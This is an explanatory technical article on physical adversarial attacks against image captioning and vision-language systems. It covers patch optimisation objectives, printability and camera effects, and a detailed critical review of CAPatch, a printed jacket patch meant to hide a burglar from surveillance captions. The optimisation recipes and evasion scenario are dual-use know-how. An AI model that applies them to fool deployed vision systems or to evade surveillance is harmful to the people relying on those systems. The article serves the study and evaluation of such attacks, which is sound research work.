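# Physical-World Adversarial Triggers Against Image Captioning and Vision-Language Systems

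## How a camera image becomes a sentence, and how an object in the scene can change it

A physical trigger is anything someone places in a real scene, or projects onto it, to change the text an AI system generates from a camera image of that scene. It may be a printed pattern, a written sign, a patch of coloured light or a plain household object. An image captioning system generates a sentence describing a picture. A vision-language model (VLM) takes a picture and text as input and responds in text; when the input text is a question about the picture, the task is called visual question answering (VQA). Surveillance operators can use such systems to search footage, and blind people can use them to learn what is in front of them.

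The attacker in these cases never touches the computer because, as *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) points out, access to the scene is enough. However, ink, light, distance, lens and image processing all affect the trigger before it reaches the model.

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, optimised to exploit the model's arithmetic and change its output when the pattern appears in the camera's view. Typographic attacks exploit the model's ability to read by placing misleading words in the scene. When those words are an instruction rather than just a false label, the attack is a physical prompt injection. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone hides in the model during training and that appears when a chosen trigger is in view. Following an image through the two designs that attackers have faced helps explain why these attacks can work.

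### The older captioner

Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, described the design that most early attacks took as their target. An encoder, here a convolutional neural network (a stack of learned image filters), turns the picture into feature vectors $a_1, \dots, a_L$, each standing for one part of the picture. A decoder, a recurrent network of the LSTM type, then writes the caption one word at a time. Between them sits an attention module. Before word number $t$, it scores every region $i$ against the decoder's current internal state $h_{t-1}$ and converts the scores $e_{ti}$ into weights that add up to one:

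$$\alpha_{ti} = \frac{\exp(e_{ti})}{\sum_{k=1}^{L}\exp(e_{tk})}, \qquad \hat z_t = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \alpha_{ti}\, a_i .$$

The decoder combines the weighted average $\hat z_t$ with its own state and the previous word to compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary.

An object in one corner of the frame contributes only a few of the vectors $a_i$. If attention gives them little weight, the object has little effect on the decoder, however strange its features are. Giving them more weight takes weight away from the rest of the scene, because the total is fixed. The state $h_{t-1}$ also depends on the words already written, so a false word early in the sentence shifts the weights for later words. An attack therefore has to succeed at the encoder, the attention module and the decoder. *CAPatch* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach with a patch printed for volunteers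 to wear on their jackets.

### The vision-language model

Current VLMs keep the split between a part that processes the image and a part that writes, but the writer is now a large language model. The image part often starts from an encoder trained the way Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP. They collected 400 million images with accompanying texts from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Take a batch of $N$ pairs, and let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the vectors, scaled to length one, for image $i$ and text $j$. With a learned temperature $\tau$, the similarity is $s_{ij} = e^{\tau} u_i \cdot v_j$, and the training loss is

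$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The loss falls when each image lies close to its own text and far from the other texts in the batch. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong texts.

An encoder trained like this keeps the information a caption would mention. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) describes such encoders as emphasising high-level meaning while discarding texture and fine spatial structure. Radford and colleagues also found that CLIP had learned to recognise printed text without being trained separately to do so.

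*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical pipeline with three parts: a vision encoder, a small two-layer network that merges each 2 × 2 block of image features into one vector of the size the language model expects, and the language model. In the preceding Qwen2.5-VL, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains, the image vectors enter the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token". *Hawkeye* (2026) writes the last step as $\hat y = \arg\max_y P_\theta(y \mid I, p)$, where the output is the most probable answer $y$ given the image $I$ and the prompt $p$. This expression doesn't distinguish the user's influence on $y$ from the influence of a sign on a wall. Developers also put considerable effort into training these models to read text. The Qwen3-VL training data include about 30 million in-house samples for text recognition, and a model that reads street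 signs well will also read an attacker's sign well.

An object's share of the model's image input is roughly its share of the picture. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) gives the input sizes for two common models. LLaVA-1.5-13B shrinks every picture to 336 × 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24 × 24 grid, which makes 576 image vectors. InternVL3.5-14B takes 448 × 448 pixels and produces 256 vectors. A patch that fills 5% of the picture therefore supplies about 29 of LLaVA's 576 vectors, and the share would be similar in the older type of captioner.

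Some recent systems drop the encoder and pass image patches almost directly to the language model. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) lists Gemma 4 12B Unified as an example. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) reports that most models still use pretrained encoders.

### Invisible changes to image files

Attacks on captions began inside the computer. An adversarial example, in the original sense, is an input that looks the same to a person as an ordinary one but makes the model answer wrongly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, brought the idea to captioning with an algorithm they named Show-and-Fool. For an image $I$ it searches for a small change $\delta$ to the pixel values that solves

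$$\min_{\delta}\; c\cdot \text{loss}(I+\delta) + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 .$$

The second term keeps the change small. The loss is low when, at each position in the sentence, the target word scores higher than every other word in the vocabulary. The constant $c$ sets how much visible distortion the attacker will accept to lower the loss.

They tested this on 1,000 MSCOCO photographs against the Show-and-Tell captioner, using the caption of another randomly chosen photograph as each target. The model produced the target sentence word for word in 95.8% of cases. For example, it captioned a photograph of a stop sign at a roadside as a brown teddy bear on a bed. Requiring only one to three chosen keywords in the caption raised the success rate slightly in most settings, to between 96.0% and 97.5%.

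Chen and colleagues also tried fooling the encoder alone, using standard attacks on image classifiers. These attacks succeeded every time against the classifier, but they brought the target concept into the caption in only 34.5% and 22.4% of cases, even though any loosely related word counted ("food" would do for "broccoli"). The researchers also fed their altered images to a second captioner, and many of the false captions carried over in recognisable form. This required a much larger change to the images, with the average size of $\delta$ rising from about 2.2 to about 22.

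All of this happened in image files, so the evidence on printing comes from a related experiment. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used an office printer and a phone camera to test adversarial images made for Inception v3, a classifier of the same type that Chen and colleagues later used as their encoder. One set of trials included only images that the classifier labelled correctly when clean and confidently mislabelled when altered. The subtlest method changes the image step by step toward a specific false label. After printing and photographing, the classifier again gave the right answer for 87.5% to 93.1% of the images altered this way. Images altered by a cruder method, which shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in a single step, still fooled the classifier far more often. At that method's strongest setting, the classifier returned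 to the right answer for only 5.1% of the images.

Kurakin and colleagues attribute the difference to "subtle co-adaptations." The fine method finds pixel values that work only in exact combination, and a printer does not reproduce exact combinations. Show-and-Fool is also a fine method, and it has to produce a whole sentence, whereas the classifier attack had to produce only one label. The 87.5% to 93.1% figure probably understates how often printing would defeat Show-and-Fool, because it counts only images for which the correct label came back. An image that lost its target label and got some third label would still count as a surviving attack.

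### The patch, and the average it has to win

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement that the pattern be invisible. They let it take any appearance but confined it to a small area, and they designed it to work in any scene and at any position. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When a printed sticker was placed beside the banana, the classifier's label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

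Carried over from class labels to sentences, their objective reads

$$p^{*} = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\; t\sim T,\; l\sim L}\left[-\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log P_\theta\big(S_k \mid A(p,x,l,t),\, q,\, S_1,\dots,S_{k-1}\big)\right].$$

Here $p$ is the trigger, for instance the colours of a patch. The scene $x$ is drawn from a collection $X$ of training photographs. The transformation $t$ (a rotation, or a change of size or brightness) is drawn from a range $T$ that the attacker chooses, and the position $l$ from a range $L$. The operator $A$ transforms the trigger and pastes it into the scene. $S_1, \dots, S_n$ are the words of the sentence the attacker wants, $q$ is the user's question (a plain captioner has none), and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the next word. The sum in brackets is the loss toward the target sentence, and $\mathbb{E}$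 denotes its average over the random draws. In practice the attacker draws a handful of scenes, transformations and positions, computes how the loss changes with each colour value in $p$, adjusts $p$ slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats.

If $X$ contains many photographs, the result is a universal trigger, which should work in scenes the attacker never photographed, whereas a single photograph produces a trigger for that picture only.

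Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced the average over $T$ in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* and named it expectation over transformation (EOT). The printing experiment shows why it is needed. A pattern optimised for one exact view depends on details of that view, including coincidences of pixel alignment that a slight turn of the camera undoes. Such a pattern scores badly on average, so optimising the average favours coarser patterns that work from most views. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a texture optimised in this way and took 100 photographs while walking around it. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of them, something else wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2. The attack worked less often on a baseball meant to pass for an espresso, which was labelled an espresso in 59 photographs, something else wrong in 31, and a baseball in 10.

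Athalye and colleagues note that EOT needs a stronger pattern as the range $T$ widens, and that it is not guaranteed to work for views outside that range. Their physical objects had to work at any rotation and in light between half and double strength, but the simulated camera distance ran only from 2.5 to 3.0 units. The problem is much harder for an attacker who does not know whether the camera is two metres away or twenty.

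Brown and colleagues also raise a question about captions that they do not test. They argue that a classifier must give one label, so it learns to pick the most salient object in the frame, and that their patch is more salient than a banana. A system that reports several objects might then name the toaster and still report the banana. Adding a false object to a caption is different from removing a true one, which is what a burglar would need.

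The objective works on recent captioners, at least when the pattern is inserted digitally. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) used 20 photographs to optimise one pattern for BLIP, a captioner built on the transformer architecture that language models use. The pattern occupied 7 of the 577 image patches, about 1.2% of the picture, and produced the target captions on unseen images 94% to 96% of the time. The attack needs full access to the model.

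### From the printer to the model

According to *AdvScene* (2026), a physical patch must still work after being printed and captured by a camera, and under changes in viewpoint, distance, lighting and sensor noise. Each of these degrades the patch in a different way.

Printing removes colours. A screen can show colours that no ink reproduces, and even the reproducible ones shift. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) found large pixel-level differences between digital patches and their prints from an industrial printer costing about $35,000. *TRAP* (2026), an attack on robot-control models, reports that a patch optimised only in digital form "generally fails" once printed. Its remedy is to print a colour board, photograph it, and train a small network to predict how each colour will come out. The older remedy adds two penalties to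 the loss, which *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) writes, in essence, as

$$L_{TV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{h_{i,j}^2 + v_{i,j}^2}, \qquad L_{NPS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\lvert p_{i,j} - c_{\text{print}}\rvert ,$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels in the patch, $p_{i,j}$ is the colour value of one pixel, and $h_{i,j}$ and $v_{i,j}$ are the differences between that value and those of the neighbours to the right and below. The total variation term $L_{TV}$ grows with abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, which printers and cameras smear. The non-printability score $L_{NPS}$ grows as the colours depart from a list $c_{\text{print}}$ that the printer can produce.

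Light changes an image's brightness and contrast, and distance reduces the number of pixels an object covers. When Kurakin and colleagues altered brightness and contrast in software, most adversarial images kept their effect, but changes in real lighting seem to weaken attacks more. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) filmed a printed patch meant to hide people from a detector and found that it weakened as the light grew stronger. The patch also weakened with distance, as the detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, recovered from 60% to 85% between 0 and 9 metres. For a VLM such as LLaVA, if the 336-pixel width of the input spans a scene four metres wide, a sign 30 centimetres wide covers about 25 pixels, less than two cells of the grid. Models that accept images at full resolution capture a small trigger, like any small object, in more pixels.

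The lens and sensor add blur and noise, and the camera then usually compresses the picture. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, blur, noise and JPEG compression disrupted attacks much more than brightness changes did, undoing up to 80% or 90% of the subtler ones.

Researchers ignored the camera's software longer than any other step. Between the sensor and the saved picture, an image signal processor removes noise and adjusts white balance and tone, and every manufacturer does this differently. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues used two cameras and four phones to photograph people wearing the same patches. A well-known older patch hid the wearer in 35% of pictures from the Canon, 20% from the Sony and none from the iPhone. Another patch, which had succeeded 44.5% of the time in digital tests, succeeded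 in 5% of pictures from the iPhone and none from the other five devices. Wei and colleagues then added a simulated image processor to the optimisation, with its settings chosen to resist the patch as strongly as possible. The resulting patch succeeded in 90% to 100% of pictures on every device. Camera processing can therefore defeat a patch designed without accounting for it, but it is not a dependable defence.

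### Reading a success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test images or video frames in which the attack meets its stated goal. ASRs for attacks with different goals can't be compared directly. Chen and colleagues counted a success only when the caption matched word for word, while Wei and colleagues counted people whom the detector found without the patch and missed with it. Even for the same object, the turtle, the ASR is 82% if the goal is "rifle" and 98% if any wrong answer counts.

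An attack's success rate also depends on what the attacker knew. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the target model's parameters and gradients, which the optimisation above requires. A black-box attacker lacks this access and often relies on transfer, which is a trigger's success on a model or scene it was not optimised for. Brown and colleagues tested transfer by training a patch on four classifiers and trying it on a fifth. They also tried a printed patch on a phone app whose model they could not access, and it worked only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. Wei and colleagues extend the question to whether the attacker knows the camera, since most earlier patch attacks had in effect assumed this.

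Models also make mistakes without any attack. In one of Kurakin and colleagues' trials with randomly chosen images, the classifier got 52% of the adversarial photographs wrong, but also 36% of the clean ones. Captioning models make such mistakes too. Xu and colleagues show several from their own model, including a caption that describes a man "wearing a hat and a hat on a skateboard". An object without an adversarial pattern may also cause errors by covering something or drawing attention to itself. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), a study of patches on vehicles viewed from above, concludes that much of the reported success against detectors in its setting comes from applying any object of comparable size. A fair test therefore needs a control of the same size. Brown and colleagues used a picture of a real toaster, and Wei and colleagues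 used a patch of random noise, which hid nobody on any of the six devices.

Finally, many patches have never been tested with a camera. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* notes that earlier work measured success mainly in digital images and that its real-world tests were usually limited and qualitative. Tests that do use photographs may use only a few. Each of Wei and colleagues' percentages per camera is based on 20 pictures, so a single picture changes it by five points. The decal study found a success rate of 12.1% in simulation. Its physical trials showed only that the rate was at most 13.3%, and there were too few of them to tell whether the attack was harder in the real world than in simulation.

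## A patch worn on a jacket that replaces surveillance captions

A patch like Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker might add an object to a caption, but an intruder needs to remove one. In August 2023, Zhang and colleagues presented CAPatch, which they describe as the first physical patch built to change the rest of the caption as well. In their scenario, an unattended home-security system turns its video into a text log, and a burglar wears the patch on the outside of a jacket.

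The patch serves two goals. Caption replacement, which the paper calls a "caption makeover attack", makes the captioner output a sentence unrelated to the scene. Keyword hiding only has to keep a decisive word such as "man" out of the caption. The burglar needs only keyword hiding, which should also be easier because any caption that doesn't mention a person will do.

The attacker in this scenario knows where the camera is and can face the patch toward it, but never sees the camera's pictures. CAPatch therefore has to be a universal trigger. The attacker also needs white-box access to some captioning model to compute the pattern.

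### A bird in the caption, and the man still there

Zhang and colleagues first checked whether they needed a new method. They used the method of Brown and colleagues to optimise one patch to make the image classifier ResNet-101 output "bus" and another to make it output "bird". They pasted each patch into 1,000 random photographs and ran Show-Attend-and-Tell, the captioner of Xu and colleagues, on the results, with the same ResNet-101 as its encoder. This setting favours the attacker because the network that the patch fools also supplies the decoder's features.

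The word "bus" entered 40.4% of the captions and "bird" 32.1%. Words such as "man" and "person" disappeared in only 11.0% of cases with the bus patch and 10.7% with the bird patch. Some of the new captions made no sense. The captioner described a horse grazing in a field as "eating a large bird in the grass". For a photograph of people on a bench, it described a man on the bench with a bird beside him. Chen and colleagues had found the same limit with invisible changes to image files, so the patch format is not the cause.

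The bird features add another object to the caption, but the regions showing the man still lead the decoder to output "man". To keep that word out of the caption, the patch must outweigh those regions when the decoder chooses the noun.

### The four parts of the loss

CAPatch's loss covers the whole path from picture to sentence:

$$L = L_{\text{cap}} + \lambda_d L_{\text{det}} + \lambda_a L_{\text{att}} + \lambda_s L_{TV}.$$

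The four terms concern the target words, detection, attention and colour smoothness. The researchers set the weights $\lambda$ by hand and note that better values may exist.

The first step is detecting the patch, which matters for only one of the three captioners attacked, Bottom-Up Top-Down. Its encoder is an object detector, Faster R-CNN, and only the regions that the detector selects reach the decoder. If it doesn't select the patch, the decoder receives no features for it. The other two captioners, Show-Attend-and-Tell and a relative called Att2in, divide the picture into a uniform grid and pass every cell to the decoder. The paper labels Att2in "SCST", after self-critical sequence training, the reinforcement learning method behind it.

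Faster R-CNN starts from a fixed set of reference boxes spread over the picture, called anchors. Its first stage estimates the probability that each anchor contains an object. The second stage adjusts the promising boxes and assigns each one a class with a probability, and boxes below a threshold drop out. The detection loss has one sum for each hurdle:

$$L_{\text{det}} = -\sum_{a\in A}\log p^{\text{rpn}}_a \;-\; \lambda_1\sum_{b\in B}\text{IoA}(b, b_{\text{patch}}) \;-\; \lambda_2\sum_{b\in B'}\log p^{\text{cls}}_b .$$

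$A$ is the set of anchors centred on the patch, and $p^{\text{rpn}}_a$ is the first-stage probability for anchor $a$. $B$ is the set of adjusted boxes, and IoA is the area a box shares with the patch, divided by the area of the patch. $B'$ contains the boxes with an IoA above 0.7, and $p^{\text{cls}}_b$ is the class probability of box $b$. Minimising the loss pushes the detector to propose boxes at the patch, stretch them over it, and keep them above the threshold.

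The number of boxes containing the patch matters here because each one gives the decoder a feature vector of the same size. In the paper's one illustration, the detection loss raises that number from two to four. The class of a box doesn't matter, unlike in attacks on object detectors. Nor does it matter if a box extends far beyond the patch, since a box around the whole man and the patch on his chest still has an IoA of 1.

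The next term pulls attention toward the patch. With $\alpha_{ti}$ for the weight of region $i$ at word $t$, as in the attention formula given earlier, it reads

$$L_{\text{att}} = \sum_{t\in T}\max\Big\{-\sum_{i\in R}\alpha_{ti},\; -0.35\Big\}.$$

$R$ is the set of regions that largely overlap the patch. For each word in $T$, the loss falls as these regions gain attention and stops falling once they hold 35% of the total. The standard patch in the digital tests covers 6.25% of the picture, so it would get about 6.25% of the attention if attention were spread evenly over the grid. The 35% cap is roughly five and a half times that share.

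$T$ contains only the content words of the target sentence (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and numerals). A decoder predicts function words such as "a", "of" and "over" mostly from the words before them and hardly from the picture, so more attention to the patch helps little with those words. Too much attention makes the caption worse, as the paper shows on a street scene of people with umbrellas, where the target was "A bird is flying over a body of water." Without the attention term, the captioner produced "A man is flying a kite in the water", which includes the target's flying and water but still describes a man. A moderate attention term produced the target sentence, and an excessive one produced "A bird is flying over a bird."

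The caption loss then forces the words themselves:

$$L_{\text{cap}} = \sum_{t}\max\Big\{\max_{k\neq S_t} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(S_t)},\; -1\Big\}.$$

Here $z_t^{(k)}$ is the decoder's score for vocabulary word $k$ at position $t$, before the scores are converted to probabilities, and $S_t$ is the target word. Each term is the highest score among the other words minus the target word's score, with a minimum of −1. Chen and colleagues used the same expression in Show-and-Fool.

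Take the second word of the bird sentence. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, with the following scores, made up for illustration, at three moments in the optimisation:

| Moment | "man" | "bird" (target) | "dog" | Best rival minus target | Loss for this word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7.2 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Later | 6.0 | 6.4 | 4.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Later still | 5.2 | 6.9 | 3.8 | −1.7 | −1.0 |

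At the start, the decoder would write "man". The gradient therefore points toward colour changes that raise the score of "bird" or lower that of "man". The score of "dog" has no effect because "dog" isn't the closest rival. Later, "bird" wins so narrowly that a little camera blur could reverse the order. The optimisation therefore continues to widen the lead until it reaches 1, when "bird" is about 2.7 times as probable as its nearest rival. Beyond that lead, this term of the loss is flat, so the optimisation works on the other words.

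During optimisation, the researchers feed the decoder the preceding words of the target caption. When the patch is in use, the decoder uses the words it has just generated instead. If the printed patch fails to make the decoder choose "bird" and the caption starts with "A man", the decoder chooses every later word in a context the patch wasn't optimised for. One wrong word can therefore ruin a caption replacement, but it doesn't necessarily ruin keyword hiding. Hiding has no separate loss function. It uses the same patch, which is optimised toward a sentence without people, and succeeds with any caption that leaves people out.

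The last term is the total variation penalty $L_{TV}$ described earlier. Optimisation also runs over random changes in size, rotation, brightness and contrast (EOT). The loss doesn't penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce, and it doesn't model the printer or camera. The random transformations don't include slanted views or folds in cloth.

### Results on image files

Zhang and colleagues optimised 18 patches, one for each combination of three captioners and six target captions. The targets were short sentences about a bird over water, a cat on a bench, a dog with a frisbee, elephants, a fire hydrant and a bathroom. They used 5,000 MSCOCO photographs for optimisation and another 5,000 for testing. The photographs were resized to 600 × 600 pixels, and the patch was 150 × 150. For keyword hiding, they kept the roughly 2,000 test photographs whose captions normally include one of eleven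 words: person, people, man, woman, men, women, girl, boy, girls, boys or player.

Averaged over the six targets, replacement succeeded in 90.3% of pictures for Show-Attend-and-Tell, 84.8% for Att2in and 65.3% for Bottom-Up Top-Down. Hiding succeeded in 91.7%, 94.4% and 71.9%, respectively. These averages come from the paper's results table; its text gives slightly lower figures for Show-Attend-and-Tell, 88.9% for replacement and 90.5% for hiding. Bottom-Up Top-Down resisted the patch better, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its detector, because a detector may not pass on the patch's features, whereas a grid encoder always does.

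Success rates varied widely between target sentences, which the averages don't show. Against Bottom-Up Top-Down, replacement worked 87.1% of the time for the dog with the frisbee and 41.7% for the elephants. The elephant sentence was also the hardest for Att2in, at 60.1%, even though the same patch hid people in 97.9% of pictures. In the paper's table the elephants are standing "in the glass". If that isn't a misprint for "grass", it may explain the difficulty, because a captioner can hardly be made to produce a sentence unlike any it learned. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using only targets that their captioner had written for other photographs.

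Patch size made an even larger difference. The table below gives the results for the bird sentence, with a patch optimised at each size. The first figure in each cell is for replacement and the second is for hiding.

| Patch width (share of picture) | Show-Attend-and-Tell | Att2in | Bottom-Up Top-Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels (2.8%) | 25.4% / 54.6% | 50.9% / 76.9% | 16.2% / 26.5% |
| 150 pixels (6.25%) | 87.8% / 93.2% | 90.2% / 93.3% | 72.5% / 79.3% |
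| 200 pixels (11.1%) | 98.8% / 99.0% | 99.0% / 99.5% | 89.1% / 93.4% |

A patch can work at a size other than the one the researchers optimised it for. When they shrank the 150-pixel patch to 120 pixels, as if the wearer had stepped back, it still replaced over 54% of captions and hid the person in over 81%. Tilting the patch by 10 degrees in the picture plane, the largest tilt they tested, lowered replacement success by up to 12 percentage points at 120 pixels and by at most 4 at 180 pixels.

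The scene also affects the attack, in different ways for the two kinds of encoder. In a grid captioner such as Att2in, a large object fills many grid cells and so competes with the patch. A 120-pixel patch replaced 87.5% of Att2in's captions when the largest object took up less than a tenth of the picture, and 42.9% when it took up more than nine tenths. Bottom-Up Top-Down gives every detected box a vector of the same size, so object size hardly affected replacement, but the number of objects did. With a 150-pixel patch, replacement fell from 69.5% in pictures with at most three objects to 37.1% in pictures with thirty or more. The patch was also less effective against this captioner near the edge of the picture, where the detector has fewer anchors.

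As a baseline, the researchers pasted a square of random noise into the pictures. It replaced no captions and hid people in 2.8% to 4.3% of pictures, so covering part of the picture explains very little of CAPatch's success. They also computed a patch from the same training photographs using Show-and-Fool's optimisation. It never produced the target caption and hid people in 5.4% to 23.1% of pictures.

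The Show-and-Fool result is odd, because its caption loss is the same as CAPatch's. Zhang and colleagues credit the detection and attention terms for the difference, but the two grid captioners don't use the detection term. For them, the attention term and any other differences in the optimisation would have to account for the whole gap between 0% and about 90%. The paper doesn't report success rates with each term removed in turn. Its evidence for the attention term's effect is the street scene with the umbrellas, which is a persuasive illustration but only one picture.

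### Four volunteers in front of a phone

For the physical test, the researchers printed the bird patch on paper at 30 × 30 cm and attached it to the front of four men's clothes: a black and white sweater, a blue striped shirt, a green hoody and a dark blue jacket. The men raised and lowered their arms while an iPhone 12 recorded them at 30 frames per second in 300 lux, roughly the light of an office. Each video lasted five seconds, and Att2in captioned all 150 frames. The patch filled about 5% of the frame. Judging by the patch sizes in the later distance test, the men stood a little over two metres away.

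| Video resolution | Caption replaced, average (lowest to highest of the four men) | Person hidden, average (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| 360p | 16.7% (2.0% to 35.3%) | 76.8% (9.3% to 100%) |
| 480p | 68.9% (47.3% to 92.7%) | 86.5% (47.3% to 100%) |
| 720p | 90.2% (88.7% to 92.7%) | 98.8% (95.3% to 100%) |
| 1080p | 94.5% (84.7% to 100%) | 100% |
| 4K | 95.4% (92.7% to 100%) | 100% |

The 73.1% success rate in the paper's abstract is the average of the replacement column. It is a poor summary because it combines near failure at 360p with near-certain success at 1080p, and no single camera would have produced that rate. The average for keyword hiding is 92.4%.

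Pixel counts may explain the levelling-off above 720p. A patch that fills 5% of a widescreen frame is about 107 pixels wide at 360p, 143 at 480p and 320 at 1080p, compared with 150 for the digital patch. If the video frames were also reduced to 600 × 600 pixels, as the digital pictures were, most of the extra detail at 1080p and 4K never reached the captioner.

At 360p, the patch hid the man in the dark blue jacket in only 9.3% of frames, against 98% to 100% for the other three. For the man in the sweater, the captioner produced the bird sentence in only 16% of the 360p frames. In the other 84% it wrote something else that contained none of the eleven words for a person. The paper doesn't report those captions. A caption about "a skier" or "a child" would presumably have counted as a success, because neither word is on the list.

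At 1080p, the other two captioners were no more resistant to the patch. Show-Attend-and-Tell produced the bird sentence in 94.0% of frames and Bottom-Up Top-Down in 91.8%, and hiding succeeded in every frame.

Light had a modest effect. In a nearly dark hallway, at 2 lux, replacement succeeded in 78.7% of frames. In four brighter places, from another hallway at 130 lux to outdoors at 1,100 lux, the success rate ranged from 93.3% to 98.7%. Hiding succeeded in at least 95.3% of frames at every light level. The printed patch against person detectors described earlier weakened as the light grew stronger, but CAPatch shows no sign of that. However, 1,100 lux is typical of a dull, overcast day and far below direct sun. Each light level was also tested in only one five-second video, each in a different place, so the effects of light and place can't be separated.

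Replacement rates were slightly higher with two surveillance cameras than with the phone, at 96.3% for an EZVIZ C6C and 98.9% for a Lenovo C3. The hiding rate was 100% for both. These results are better than the experiments of Wei and colleagues would suggest, where a patch that worked with one camera could fail completely with another. CAPatch's loss has no term for camera processing, but its patch was large in the frame and was optimised across changes in brightness and contrast, which may be why it worked with all three devices.

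To test the effect of distance, the researchers filmed a volunteer walking from 3.2 metres to 0.9 metres from the phone, so that the patch grew from 2.5% to 25% of the frame. The replacement rate stayed above 80% from 2.9 metres inward, and the hiding rate stayed above 80% for the whole walk. These are short distances for a surveillance camera. At ten metres, the patch would have to be about 94 cm wide to fill 2.5% of the frame through the same lens, which is too wide for a jacket. Zhang and colleagues say that a longer 78 mm lens extends the limits to 8.7 metres for replacement and 9.6 metres for hiding. Both figures are exactly three times the distances for the phone's normal lens, so they appear to be calculated rather than measured.

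### How far the numbers go

At 1080p the captioner produced the bird sentence in 567 of 600 frames. If those were 600 separate trials, the standard error of the 94.5% would be 0.9 percentage points. But successive frames of a five-second video show the same man in the same place under the same light, and they tend to succeed or fail together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, discusses this problem for test questions that come in related groups. His correction amounts in essence to

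$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2},$$

where $s_{i,c}$ is 1 if the attack succeeded in frame $i$ of video $c$ and 0 if it failed, $\bar s$ is the overall success rate and $n$ is the number of frames. With four videos at 84.7%, 93.3%, 100% and 100%, the standard error comes to 3.1 points, more than three times the naive figure. Even this is probably too small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, ran simulations in which such corrected error bars were still too narrow when data were scarce, and four videos are very few.

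The perfect score for hiding at 1080p has the same weakness. With no failures, the usual formula wrongly gives an error of zero. In the extreme case where all frames of a video succeed or fail together, the evidence is four successes in four trials. The Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small samples then runs from about 48% to just under 100%. That is too pessimistic for CAPatch as a whole, because hiding also worked in the videos from other rooms and with other cameras. The results seem to show that the patch usually hid its wearer at close range, but they are much weaker evidence that it always did.

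The attack also worked better physically than digitally, although printing normally weakens a patch. For the same bird sentence and a slightly larger patch, replacement against Bottom-Up Top-Down succeeded in 72.5% of the digital pictures, compared with 91.8% of the video frames. The printed patch can't be better than its digital original, so the scenes must have been easier. Each showed a person standing in front of a camera with a flat sheet of paper on his chest, whereas the digital test used thousands of varied photographs and put the patch anywhere in them. In the digital results for that captioner, a central patch and a scene with few objects both favoured the attack, which may explain the difference. The researchers didn't try a harder test, such as a cluttered shop or a camera looking down from a ceiling corner.

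The CAPatch tests on volunteers also didn't include a plain or randomly coloured sheet of the same size, and the paper doesn't report how often the captioner mentioned a man when the volunteers wore nothing unusual. The digital noise test suggests that covering part of the picture seldom hides a person, but the noise in that test rarely covered the middle of someone's chest. The missing control matters less for replacement, because a blank sheet is very unlikely to produce a caption about a bird over water. But the scoring rule is less clear than Chen and colleagues' word-for-word match, because the CAPatch paper doesn't state how close a caption had to be to the target to count as a success.

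All the physical figures come from a single target sentence, which describes a bird over a body of water. If that caption appeared in the log for a hallway camera, it would make any reader suspicious. In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues mention a more believable alternative, "The wind is blowing the door", but they didn't test it on image files or with a printed patch. The elephant results show how much success can depend on the target sentence. If only software reads the log, searching for words such as "man", the caption doesn't need to be plausible, and the hiding figures are the relevant ones.

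The physical tests were white-box, meaning the attacker knew the captioner's internals. The researchers tested the black-box case, where the attacker lacks that knowledge, digitally on eight captioners, four sharing a ResNet-101 encoder and four a Faster R-CNN encoder. They optimised the patch with the dog and frisbee on one captioner and tried it on others with the same encoder. Replacement succeeded in 31.3% of cases on average and hiding in 70.1%.

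The test doesn't support their conclusion that the attack works "even without any prior information about the victim". Sharing an encoder with the target is a lot of prior information, and they left out transfer between encoders because, they say, features hardly carry over. An attacker who guessed the wrong encoder would presumably do much worse than 31.3% and 70.1%, and an attacker with a printed patch would do worse still. They are more careful in their list of limitations, where the need for white-box access comes first.

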